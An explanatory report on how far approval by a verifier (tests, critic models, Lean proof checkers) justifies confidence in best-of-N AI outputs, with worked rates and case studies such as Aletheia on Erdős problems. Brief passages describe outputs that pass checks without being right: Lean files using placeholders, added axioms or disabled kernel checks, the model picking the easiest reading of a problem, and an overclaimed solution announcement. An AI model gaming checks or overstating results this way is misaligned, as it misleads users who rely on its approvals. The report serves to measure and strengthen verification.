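# Calibrating confidence in outputs approved by a verifier

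## What a selection-based system is and what its approval claims

A selection-based system is an AI system that produces one or more candidate answers to a request and delivers one that a verifier accepts or ranks highest. The generator, which produces the candidates, is usually a large language model or an agent (a model that can also run commands and edit files). The verifier may be, for example, a test suite, a model acting as a critic, or a program that checks proofs. Developers build systems this way because a language model gives different answers to the same question on different tries, and a model that usually fails at a problem may still get it right one time in ten. If the verifier can pick out the correct attempt, the system does better than the model alone.

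The user sees one answer, often with a label such as "all tests passed" or "verified". The label means that a particular verifier accepted this answer or preferred it to the other candidates, which doesn't prove that the answer is correct. How often approved answers are correct depends on how good the candidates were and on the mistakes the verifier makes, and the rate can be much lower than the user would expect from the label.

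### One coding request, from generation to delivery

Suppose a developer asks a coding system to fix a program that crashes whenever someone uploads an empty file. All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* describes a pipeline that would handle the request roughly as follows. An agent attempts the repair several times, each time producing a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. The system runs regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and reproduction tests, which recreate the crash, and it discards the patches that fail. A critic model, which All Hands AI trained to predict whether a solution is good, scores the attempts, and the developer receives the surviving patch with the highest score.

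Suppose there were five patches. Two broke the upload page, and the critic scored the other three 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83. The developer gets the patch that scored 0.83. It passed the test suite, and the critic rated it above the other two. Nobody has yet shown that this patch is right, or that patches with a score of 0.83 are right 83% of the time.

The method helps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub, All Hands AI reported solving 60.6% of issues with one attempt and 66.4% with five, which still left about a third unsolved.

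Other pipelines differ in ways that change the meaning of the label. The system from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab writes ten candidate edits per issue, each with its own test. It keeps the three edits that pass the most of these tests, even if none passes all of them, then writes more tests to choose among the three. ByteDance's system filters patches with regression tests before a selector agent picks one, but if every patch fails, it keeps them all and picks anyway. A patch it delivers may therefore have failed the tests that a user assumes it passed.

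### Kinds of verifier

A test suite runs a candidate program on inputs that someone chose and compares the results with the expected ones. It is easy to run again, and its result applies only to those inputs.

A critic is a model that reads one candidate and accepts it, rejects it or scores it. Some critics are general-purpose language models prompted to judge the candidate (called "LLM judges" in the literature). Others are reward models, which developers train to output a score.

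A comparator takes two candidates and picks the better one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) uses one to decide between the two leading candidates, and runs each comparison in both orders because a model's preference can depend on which candidate comes first. The verdict is relative, so the winning candidate may still be wrong.

Proof checkers are the strictest of these verifiers. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics in such detail that a program can check every step. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong proof, and unit tests and model judges as imperfect ones. But someone must first translate the problem into the formal language, and *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) points out that the checker may then correctly confirm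 a theorem that does not match the real-world problem.

In majority voting, the system generates many candidates and returns the most common final answer. Agreement serves as the score, so the system needs no separate checker. This method suits questions with a short answer, such as a number, but is much harder to apply to a patch or an essay.

### Two ways of selecting

Drawing N candidates and delivering one of them goes by the name best-of-N, and the system can make the choice in two ways.

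A selection-based system can deliver any candidate that the verifier accepts, either by generating candidates until one passes or by picking one at random from those that passed. If none pass, it can abstain. Or it can deliver the candidate with the highest score. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, a top-score system always delivers something, even if every candidate is bad. All Hands AI's pipeline combines the two methods by filtering candidates with tests and using the critic's score to choose among those that pass.

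Neither delivering any accepted candidate nor delivering the top-scoring one is better in general. The first rule gives the average quality of everything the verifier accepts, whereas the second gives the quality of the highest-scoring candidates, which may include persuasive wrong answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared the two rules on published answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, taking the top score from Weaver (a method that pools many weak verifiers) gave 86–93% correct, against about 81% for selection by accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same top-score rule gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

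### The basic rates

The table below uses invented round numbers. A system receives 200 coding requests and writes five candidates for each, 1,000 in all. The verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. Experts then review all 1,000 without seeing the verifier's decisions. Their judgement is the reference standard, the more trusted measure of correctness used to assess the verifier.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
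|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The *base rate*, p, is the share of all candidates, accepted or not, that are correct (200 of 1,000, or 20%). The *true accept rate*, t, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate (180 of 200, or 90%). The *false accept rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one (120 of 800, or 15%).

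A verifier that accepts 90% of good work and stops 85% of bad work sounds respectable. But of the 300 candidates it accepted, only 180 are correct. That share, 60%, is the *precision*, P(correct | accepted), and it is the number that someone holding an approved output needs. It is low because wrong candidates outnumber correct ones four to one, so that a modest leak of wrong ones fills a large part of the accepted pile. (Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly from p, t and f.)

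Real verifiers can be worse. Iyengar found that a judge picked at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of the correct MATH-500 answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. For test suites, t is not always close to 100%. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested solutions listed as correct in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed the tests.

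Two more rates are shares of requests instead of candidates. The *acceptance rate* is the share of requests for which the system delivers an approved output instead of abstaining. If 140 of the 200 requests have at least one accepted candidate, the acceptance rate is 70%. *Pass@N* is the share of requests for which at least one of N candidates is correct. If the 200 correct candidates come from 80 of the requests, pass@5 is 40%.

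The system delivers an answer to 140 requests, but at most 80 of them have a correct answer to deliver, so at least 60 deliveries are wrong. At best 57% of deliveries are correct, a little under the 60% precision in the table. The two figures differ because an easy request can contribute five correct accepted candidates but only one delivery. Anyone quoting a precision should say whether it counts candidates or deliveries.

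Saldivar and Slivinski's system, Theoria, rewrites a solution as a chain of small steps and has judge models check each one. It certified solutions to 105 of 185 expert-level problems, an acceptance rate of 57%, and 91.4% of the certified solutions were correct (95% confidence interval 84.5% to 95.4%).

Pass@N needs care to estimate, since a single batch of N candidates gives a noisy answer. Brown and colleagues draw a larger batch of n per problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random N of them would include at least one:

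pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. They then average over problems. For a problem with ten candidates, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

### Two terms with several meanings

"Coverage" has at least three meanings in this literature. Brown and colleagues use it for pass@N. Stroebl and colleagues use it for how much of a program's behaviour a test suite exercises. Saldivar and Slivinski use it for the share of problems on which a verifier approves an output, which is the acceptance rate. From here on, this report uses the word only in the testing sense, as "test coverage".

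"False positive rate" is easier to misread. Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, which is f, or 15% in the table. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, which is one minus precision, or 40% in the same table. The choice of denominator can reverse a finding. On HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues report higher false positive rates for weaker models, while Iyengar reports that the rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true. A strong model writes few wrong programs, but they are nearly right and pass the tests easily. A weak model's wrong programs mostly fail, but there are so many of them that the few that pass make up a large share of all passing programs. The term "false accept rate" avoids this confusion.

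### Calibration and overtrust

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the outputs are correct. For a bare "approved" label, the stated confidence should equal the precision. Someone who assigns 60% confidence to an approved candidate from the table is calibrated.

The standard for a numerical score is stricter. Among all outputs that score 0.9, about 90% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other score. Matching the average accuracy is not enough. Suppose half of a system's outputs score 0.9, half score 0.5, and 70% are correct in each half. The average score matches the average accuracy, but the score is 20 percentage points too high for one half and 20 too low for the other. Expected calibration error, a common summary measure, captures these errors by grouping outputs into bins by score and averaging the size of the gap between score and accuracy in each bin.

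Untrained verifiers can be badly calibrated. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) examined the ratings that the model Qwen3-8B gave to candidate answers. Nearly all the ratings were 10, the maximum, and about half the answers were correct whatever the rating. After training, the model's ratings varied more and tracked accuracy much more closely. It also matters what the score is calibrated against. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) defines calibration as matching a model's confidence to the average score from a verifier. If that verifier is unreliable, a perfectly calibrated model will reproduce the verifier's errors.

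Overtrust is confidence above precision. The term comes from research on how people use automation. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* explains that it means trusting a machine more than its capabilities merit, as when a worker assumes that a factory robot will avoid hitting people but it has no such feature. In the coding case, overtrust is placing 95% confidence in an approval when precision is 60%. Undertrust is confidence below precision, and it wastes good work.

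Trust also differs from reliance, the act of depending on the system, as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes. A developer may sensibly try a patch with a 60% chance of being right if undoing it takes a minute.

### The gap between generating and selecting

No selection method can beat pass@N, because a verifier cannot choose a correct candidate that was never generated. In practice, selection can fall far short of it. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, 10,000 times each. Pass@N reached 98%, but in Iyengar's analysis, majority voting over the same answers stayed near 43%. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, pass@N rose by more than 15 points, while none of the three selection methods that Brown and colleagues tried gained even one point. Selection lagged because the model almost never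 found the right answer on 44 of the 128 problems, and a correct answer that appears only a handful of times in 10,000 loses any vote.

That result comes from older models, and the gap has largely closed on this kind of problem. Tomihari and Ichikawa report that Gemma 4 31B gets 98.6% of MATH-500 right with its first candidate and 98.4% when selecting among three, so selection did not help. The gap persists where the generator is weak for its task. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters solved 20.9% of a set of school arithmetic problems in one try and 45.5% by majority vote, against a pass@32 of 77.2%. Selecting with a perfect verifier also reached 77.2%. When the experimenters flipped a random 10% of the verifier's verdicts, accuracy dropped to 53.1%, and when they flipped half, it was no better than a single try.

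### The order of work

The first step in putting a figure on an approval is to write down what the approval is meant to show, because correct outputs can't be counted until "correct" is defined. The second is to calculate how precision changes with the number of candidates the system tried. That calculation depends on accurate values of t and f, so the third step is to look for what the verifier misses, including behaviour that a test suite never exercises and wrong outputs that a critic or comparator accepts. This step also covers correlated errors, which are mistakes that the generator and verifier, or several verifiers, make on the same items more often than independence predicts. An audit then measures precision directly by checking a random sample of approved outputs against the reference standard. The audit supports a confidence figure or a stricter threshold for acceptance. Whoever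 publishes that figure has to recheck it when the generator, the verifier or the kind of request changes.

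## State what an approval is meant to show

In practice people often leave "correct" undefined, and an output then counts as correct because it passed.

The *checked property* is what the verifier tests for, such as giving the expected result on forty inputs. The *wanted property* is what the user needs, such as handling any file a customer sends to an upload page. A verifier can misjudge the checked property, or judge it correctly and still approve an output that lacks the wanted property.

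Suppose that no output can have the wanted property without the checked one. (This isn't always so, since a good patch can fail a badly written test.) Then the precision that matters to the user is a product:

P(wanted | accepted) = P(checked | accepted) × P(wanted | checked and accepted)

A better verifier can raise the first factor to as high as 1. The second factor depends on how closely the check matches the need, which even a verifier that never errs can't improve.

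### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a public website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually useful account of that run because it includes the failures.

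Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical prose rather than a formal proof language. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components, which all run on a Gemini base model. One writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws in it, and a third component revises it. This repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit on attempts. The developers made verification a separate step because the model could spot flaws in a finished solution that it had missed while writing it.

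The verifier approved solutions to 212 of the 700 problems (30%). Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly cut the 212 to 27, and specialists then examined those closely. The reviewers could grade 200 of the 212 as correct or incorrect. The other 12 were ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

Of the 200 graded solutions, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The table shows how many of the 200 meet each of four claims, each stricter than the one above it.

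| Claim about an approved solution | Solutions | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is correct under some reading of the problem | 63 | 31.5% |
| It also answers the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| It also appears to be new | 4 | 2% |
| It also settles the whole problem, not just one part | 2 | 1% |

The precision of Aletheia's approvals ranged from 31.5% to 1%, depending on what an approval was taken to show. If it was meant to show that a solution answered the question Erdős meant, the formula gives 63/200 × 13/63, or 31.5% × 20.6% = 6.5%. A perfect checker of arguments would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions and kept the other 63. Precision would have risen to about 21%, but 50 of the 63 approved solutions would still have answered a question that Erdős wasn't asking.

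Most of those misreadings came from terms with more than one accepted definition. Bloom's site states which definitions it uses, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. In other cases the site, or Erdős himself, had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a non-trivial question exactly as the site stated it. The site had copied the question accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated it there. Feng and colleagues also found that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that nobody meant it. This is worse than misreading at random, because easy readings are also the most likely to yield a valid argument and pass.

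Of the 13 solutions that answered the intended question, nine were not new. For five of those problems, Aletheia had itself found the published solution. For the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found an earlier one. The team had once counted nine solutions as new, but that number fell as they searched the literature. After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that one of Aletheia's constructions matched a comment he had posted on Bloom's site in November 2025, and Feng and colleagues cut the count from five to four. They judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

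OpenAI had the same difficulty two months before the Aletheia run, when one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful but different from solving an unsolved problem.

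Even "the argument is correct" needs a definition. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, which cited "standard comparison theorems" instead of writing out a step. Four accepted this as common knowledge, one thought it too loose to count as a proof, and they still disagreed after discussing it. A reference standard based on expert judgement therefore needs a rule for how much detail a proof must include.

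Aletheia's benchmark results would have been a poor guide to any of this. On a set of 30 Olympiad-style problems, it returned solutions to 29, with 98.3% accuracy on those. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% and was right on more than 82% of those it answered. The comparison with the Erdős run is imperfect because that run used a substantially weaker base model. But competition problems are also self-contained, and someone has already made sure that their wording matches what the setters intended.

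A late-2025 model produced the 137 flawed solutions, and current models would probably produce fewer. I expect better proving alone to help less with the 50 misread questions, because someone still has to supply the missing definition or condition.

### What a formal proof check guarantees

Lean and similar proof checkers bring the first factor in the formula very close to 1. Lean's kernel is the small program that checks proofs. If it accepts one, the formal statement follows from the declared axioms and definitions. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from "semantic review", in which someone checks whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Kernel acceptance doesn't establish that the meanings match, and it provides no evidence that the result is new or important.

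"Lean accepted it" can also describe checks of different strictness. A file that compiles may contain a placeholder where part of the proof should be, or an added axiom that assumes the result. It may also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a tool called Comparator to guard against all of these in a benchmark that asks AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures drawn from open Erdős problems. Comparator compiles the submission in isolation and replays the whole proof through the kernel. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms and requires the theorem and every definition behind it to be identical to a trusted copy. A user still has to trust the kernel, Comparator, its isolated environment and the trusted copy of the statement.

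Erdős problem 728 shows how much can depend on how a problem is stated. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Without further conditions the answer is trivial, because setting b = n makes the gap equal to a and the two products equal, however large a is. Erdős must have intended some restriction, but the version on Bloom's site was vague about it.

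On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof for Erdős Problem #728. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system had turned it into Lean. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), the proof settled one version of the problem, but contributors to the Erdős Problems forum couldn't tell whether it was the intended one and agreed to call it a partial result. They also worked out which version they thought was intended. Barreto gave GPT-5.2 Pro that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof of it, which the forum accepted as a full solution. Lean was right to accept both proofs, but people had to decide which one solved the problem Erdős meant.

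Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom traced those nine statements to seven problems and found that only four had been unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the agent had settled only some parts or a variant. The answer to the last depends on which technical meaning of "density" is used. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third.

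The remedy is for an expert to read the formal statement before the system attempts the problem. In the Aletheia study, reviewers discovered misread questions after the system had written its answers, and working out whether solutions were new and addressed the intended problem took longer than any other step. For FrontierMath Erdős, a program translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom compared each translation with the original problem before using it in the benchmark. That review is done once per question, which takes far less work than repeating it for each answer. It won't catch everything, since the original can itself be wrong, as Erdős's wording of problem 75 was.

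Requiring a formal proof can also exclude good work. A model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because Lean's mathematical library lacks a standard result that the argument uses. The true accept rate of the whole process for valid arguments can therefore be well below 100%.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI acknowledges that verification varies and that proofs without a formal check may contain errors.

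Two manuscripts from this release can therefore deserve quite different levels of confidence. If the main result has a Lean proof that passes a strict check, a reader can treat its logic as settled, but still has to find out whether the formal theorem matches the one in the manuscript and whether anyone had proved it before. Without a Lean proof, the argument itself is also in doubt.

OpenAI made its first corrections within a day. It withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It revised 14 more, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. A complete formal proof rules out a sign error that breaks the argument, but not a missing citation or a theorem that differs between the manuscript and the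 Lean file. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because one day is too short for specialists to read the rest.

### Writing the claim down

The procedure starts with two written statements, one of what the verifier checked and one of what the user needs. The first should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the check. "Comparator accepted a proof of the theorem in this file" is specific enough, but "Verified by Lean" is too vague.

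The next step is to list the ways an output could pass and still fail the user. The model tends to choose easy readings of the request, so a good place to start is the least work that would pass the check. Ambiguous words in the request and past approvals that turned out badly can suggest others.

The last step is to mark whether the verifier could detect each failure, which depends mainly on the information it receives. Lean receives a formal statement and a proof, so it can't detect that the statement differs from what Erdős meant. If the verifier's information doesn't distinguish outputs with a certain fault from outputs without it, the verifier accepts both equally often. Then f equals t for that fault, and an approval is no evidence about whether the fault is present.

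For a Lean proof of an Erdős problem, the checked property is that Lean accepts a proof of a particular formal statement. The user wants to announce that the problem has been solved for the first time.

| How the proof could pass and still fail | Could Lean detect it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| A step does not follow | Yes | |
| The file assumes the result or alters a definition | Only under a strict check | Comparator |
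| The formal statement takes the wrong reading | No | An expert comparing it with the source |
| The source misstates the question | No | A specialist who knows the problem's history |
| Someone has already published a proof | No | A literature search and outside specialists |

The third row applies to Barreto's first proof of problem 728. Lean's acceptance alone justified announcing only that one version of the problem had a formal proof.

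In the invented example from the first section, a program crashes when someone uploads an empty file. The selected patch passed the regression and reproduction tests, and the critic scored it highest. The user needs the program to handle empty files without problems and everything else to keep working. The reproduction test uploads one empty file through the web page and checks only for a crash.

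| How the patch could pass and still fail | Could the tests detect it? | Could the critic? |
|---|---|---|
| The web page still crashes on an empty file | Yes | Possibly |
| The program discards the file without telling anyone | No | Possibly |
| Uploads from the mobile app still crash | No | Possibly, if it reads that code |
| The patch breaks a feature that has no test | No | Possibly |
| The company needs to keep empty files as records, but the request omits this | No | No |

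Most lists for software should also include the possibilities that a test checks for the wrong behaviour and that a project's maintainers reject a patch that passes every test.

"Possibly" means that the critic has the relevant information but may still miss the fault, so its error rates need to be measured. If the answer is "No" for every verifier, the developer needs a new check or a narrower claim. In this case, the developer could add a test for the mobile app and ask the company what should happen to empty files. Until then, the developer can accurately say only that the patch stops the crash on the web page and passes the existing regression tests.

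## Adjust for the number of candidates tried

When a verifier accepts a single candidate, the probability that the candidate is correct is pt / (pt + f(1 − p)). Most selection-based systems keep generating candidates until one passes, and they rarely report how many failed first. The extra tries don't change precision on any one problem, but they lower it across problems of different difficulty, sometimes a great deal.

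### Many tries at one problem

Take one problem and a system that generates candidates one at a time and delivers the first that the verifier accepts. Let a be the probability that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it at all:

a = pt

s = a + f(1 − p)

To deliver a correct answer on try k, the verifier has to reject the first k − 1 candidates and then accept a correct one. If the tries are independent, this happens with probability (1 − s)^(k − 1) × a. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to k = N gives a geometric series with the sum

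P(correct answer within N tries) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves that the same formula holds when the system draws all N candidates at once and picks one at random from those that pass. The first factor, a/s, is the precision of a single approval and doesn't depend on N. The second factor is the probability that at least one candidate passes.

The rates in the first section's table (p = 20%, t = 90%, f = 15%) give a = 0.18 and s = 0.30. If every request were equally hard, the system would perform as follows.

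| Tries allowed | Delivers a correct answer | Delivers a wrong answer | Abstains | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 12% | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 60% |
| 10 | 58% | 39% | 3% | 60% |

More tries produce more correct and more wrong answers, always in a ratio of three to two. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reports a related result, that on hard prompts the probability of a false acceptance grows with N when the system delivers the top-scoring candidate.

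When f equals t, a/s equals p, so repeated tries gain nothing over a single unchecked answer. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports a case very close to this. Choosing among 32 candidates with a verifier that checked only the format of an answer gave the right answer to 21.3% of the arithmetic problems. The figure was 21.1% for a verifier with half of its verdicts flipped at random, which is equivalent to flipping a coin.

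The formula requires the tries for a given problem to be independent. Near-duplicate candidates violate this, as Iyengar acknowledges. An agent that reads the failed test and revises its patch also violates it, because each attempt then depends on the previous one.

### Easy and hard problems together

Now suppose that half of the problems are easy for the generator (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01). The verifier accepts every correct candidate and 5% of wrong ones, so t = 1 and f = 0.05.

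On an easy problem, s is 0.525 and an approval is right 95% of the time. On a hard one, s is 0.0595 and an approval is right 17% of the time. Averaging over the two halves gives these results.

| Tries allowed | Acceptance rate | Problems answered correctly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 26% | 87% |
| 10 | 73% | 51% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 56% | 56% |

With one try, nearly all approvals come from easy problems. By the tenth try, the system has an approved answer to nearly every easy problem and to 46% of the hard ones. If it keeps trying without limit, it answers another 27 of every 100 problems, and fewer than five of those 27 answers are correct.

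The share of problems answered correctly goes up at every step, but an approved answer becomes less likely to be correct. A developer who tracks only that share will miss the decline in reliability.

Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured figure is 61%, because most of the correct answers are to the easy problems.

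Using the same f for both halves is a simplification. Iyengar found that one model used to check patches was more lenient on easy issues, which would make precision fall more slowly. Test suites also vary by problem. The public tests accepted no wrong programs on most CodeContests problems, but accepted many on a few.

### The attempt number as evidence

In the mixed example, the try on which the first approval came says a lot about whether the answer is correct.

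| First approval comes on try | Probability that it is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 18% |

The verifier rejects the first nine candidates for about one in 800 easy problems and more than half of hard ones. After nine rejections, the problem is therefore almost certainly hard, and an approved candidate's chance of being correct is little more than 17%, the figure for any hard problem.

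Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed the same pattern in mathematical solutions collected for training. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get a solution the verifier accepted, and human experts rechecked a random sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the solutions and found the same trend but far fewer errors. One judged 12.6% wrong in the last group, about a quarter of the experts' figure, so a model's recheck would have been a poor substitute for the experts'.

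Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of wrong approvals rises with every additional attempt. The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct solution, that f is above zero and the same for every problem, and that all values of p are equally likely initially. Real verifiers won't meet these conditions exactly, but the human ratings suggest that the conclusion doesn't depend closely on them.

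When a system draws a fixed batch instead of stopping at the first pass, the number of candidates that pass provides similar evidence. Suppose it draws ten candidates in the mixed example and delivers one that passed. If only one passed, the delivered candidate is correct 18% of the time, the same as a first approval on the tenth try. If two passed, it is correct 36% of the time, and if three passed, 84%.

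So a system needs to log how many candidates it generated for each request, how many the verifier accepted, and which attempt produced the delivered answer. The count should include attempts that a user discarded by pressing "retry" and attempts by other models on the same request. Without this record, a reader can only use the average for all approvals. For a system limited to ten attempts, that average is 71%, which is too low for an answer that passed on the first attempt and much too high for one that passed on the tenth.

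### Unit tests and the limit on weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues measured how much these effects matter for code. Their verifier was the unit tests supplied with each task in HumanEval or MBPP, another collection of simple programming tasks. Their reference standard was HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. They counted a program as wrongly approved if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

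The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. After removing tasks with faulty or inconsistent tests, they had 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 321 MBPP+ tasks. The original tests were often weak. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed them were correct.

With unlimited tries, a model eventually gets an approved program for every task where it has any chance of passing. Its accuracy then equals the average precision of its approvals across tasks, like the 56% in the last row of the mixed example. Stroebl and colleagues found that this limit was lower for models with lower single-try accuracy. For some models, the limit was below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so they could never catch up by trying more often.

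Finding such a limit requires a reference standard separate from the tests used as the verifier. Brown and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of GitHub issues, with one try and 56% with 250 tries. But they counted an issue as solved if any patch passed the project's tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from wrong patches that passed the tests, since at least one such patch is more likely to appear in 250 tries than in one.

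Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many tries are best when a wrong approval does harm, such as putting a hidden bug into a product. They scored each correct approval 1, each wrong approval −C, and each abstention 0, and left out the cost of computing. For each model, they replayed its 200 attempts per task in 1,000 random orders, with C set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

On this scale, an approval that is correct with probability q has an expected value of q − C(1 − q), which is positive only if q > C/(1 + C). If C = 4, meaning a wrong approval loses four times what a correct one gains, q has to exceed 80%, so the system in the mixed example should stop after two tries. With C = 1 it should stop after four, and with C = 9 it shouldn't try at all, because even a pass on the first try is less than 90% likely to be correct.

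The measured results were similar. At C = 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that Stroebl and colleagues compared, and at high enough penalties it was zero. Across their experiments, the best number was often below ten. They also built a simple model with two difficulty levels, using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, Llama had a 0.87 probability of solving each of the easier tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and a 0.13 probability of solving each of the rest. The tests accepted a quarter of its wrong programs. Even when the penalty for a wrong approval was only 0.7, the best number of tries was no more than three.

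The result varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong approvals rose slowly with the number of tries, so the best number was much higher, especially at low costs. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their verifiers were human-written tests, not model-written ones, and rejected no correct programs in the data they kept. Current models solve these tasks much more easily than the 2024 models did, but the same calculation applies to tasks they still often fail.

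### Making extra tries safer

The most direct reply to Stroebl and colleagues is to use a better verifier. Since a/s depends on f relative to t, a verifier that rejects many correct candidates can still be useful if it accepts very few wrong ones. Suppose a stricter verifier in the mixed example accepts half of the correct candidates (t = 0.5) and 0.5% of the wrong ones (f = 0.005).

| Verifier, ten tries allowed | Acceptance rate | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Precision |
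|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1, f = 0.05 | 73% | 51% | 21% | 71% |
| t = 0.5, f = 0.005 | 52% | 49% | 3% | 95% |

The stricter verifier removes most of the wrong answers and loses only two correct ones in every hundred problems, because the system has time to generate another correct candidate when the verifier rejects the first. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), the paper on Weaver, also argues that with many candidates, it is more important for a verifier's approvals to be reliable than for it to accept every correct solution.

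Multiplying f by N is a quick way to judge whether f is low enough. Iyengar shows that the chance of accepting at least one wrong candidate in N tries is at most N × f. For ten tries, this bound is 5% with the stricter verifier and 50% with the original one, which is too high to ignore.

Verifiers can improve substantially. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained selector on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where the 32 candidates included both right and wrong answers, majority voting chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the trained selector. This gain would need to be checked again on other kinds of problems.

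Another remedy is to let the system abstain, either by giving up after a few tries or by drawing a fixed batch and delivering an answer only if several candidates pass. In the mixed example with the original verifier, requiring at least three passes out of ten raises precision from 71% to 94%. The acceptance rate falls from 73% to 49%, but the share of all problems answered correctly falls only from 51% to 46%. Requiring several passes works only if wrong candidates pass independently of each other. If the generator repeats one mistake that the verifier can't detect, three passes may be no better than one.

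Abstaining can also discard correct answers when the system has no other attempt to use. Iyengar examined an agent that resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt at each. When a model checked each patch and rejected those it scored below 0.5, the share resolved fell to 25.1% because the model rejected some correct patches.

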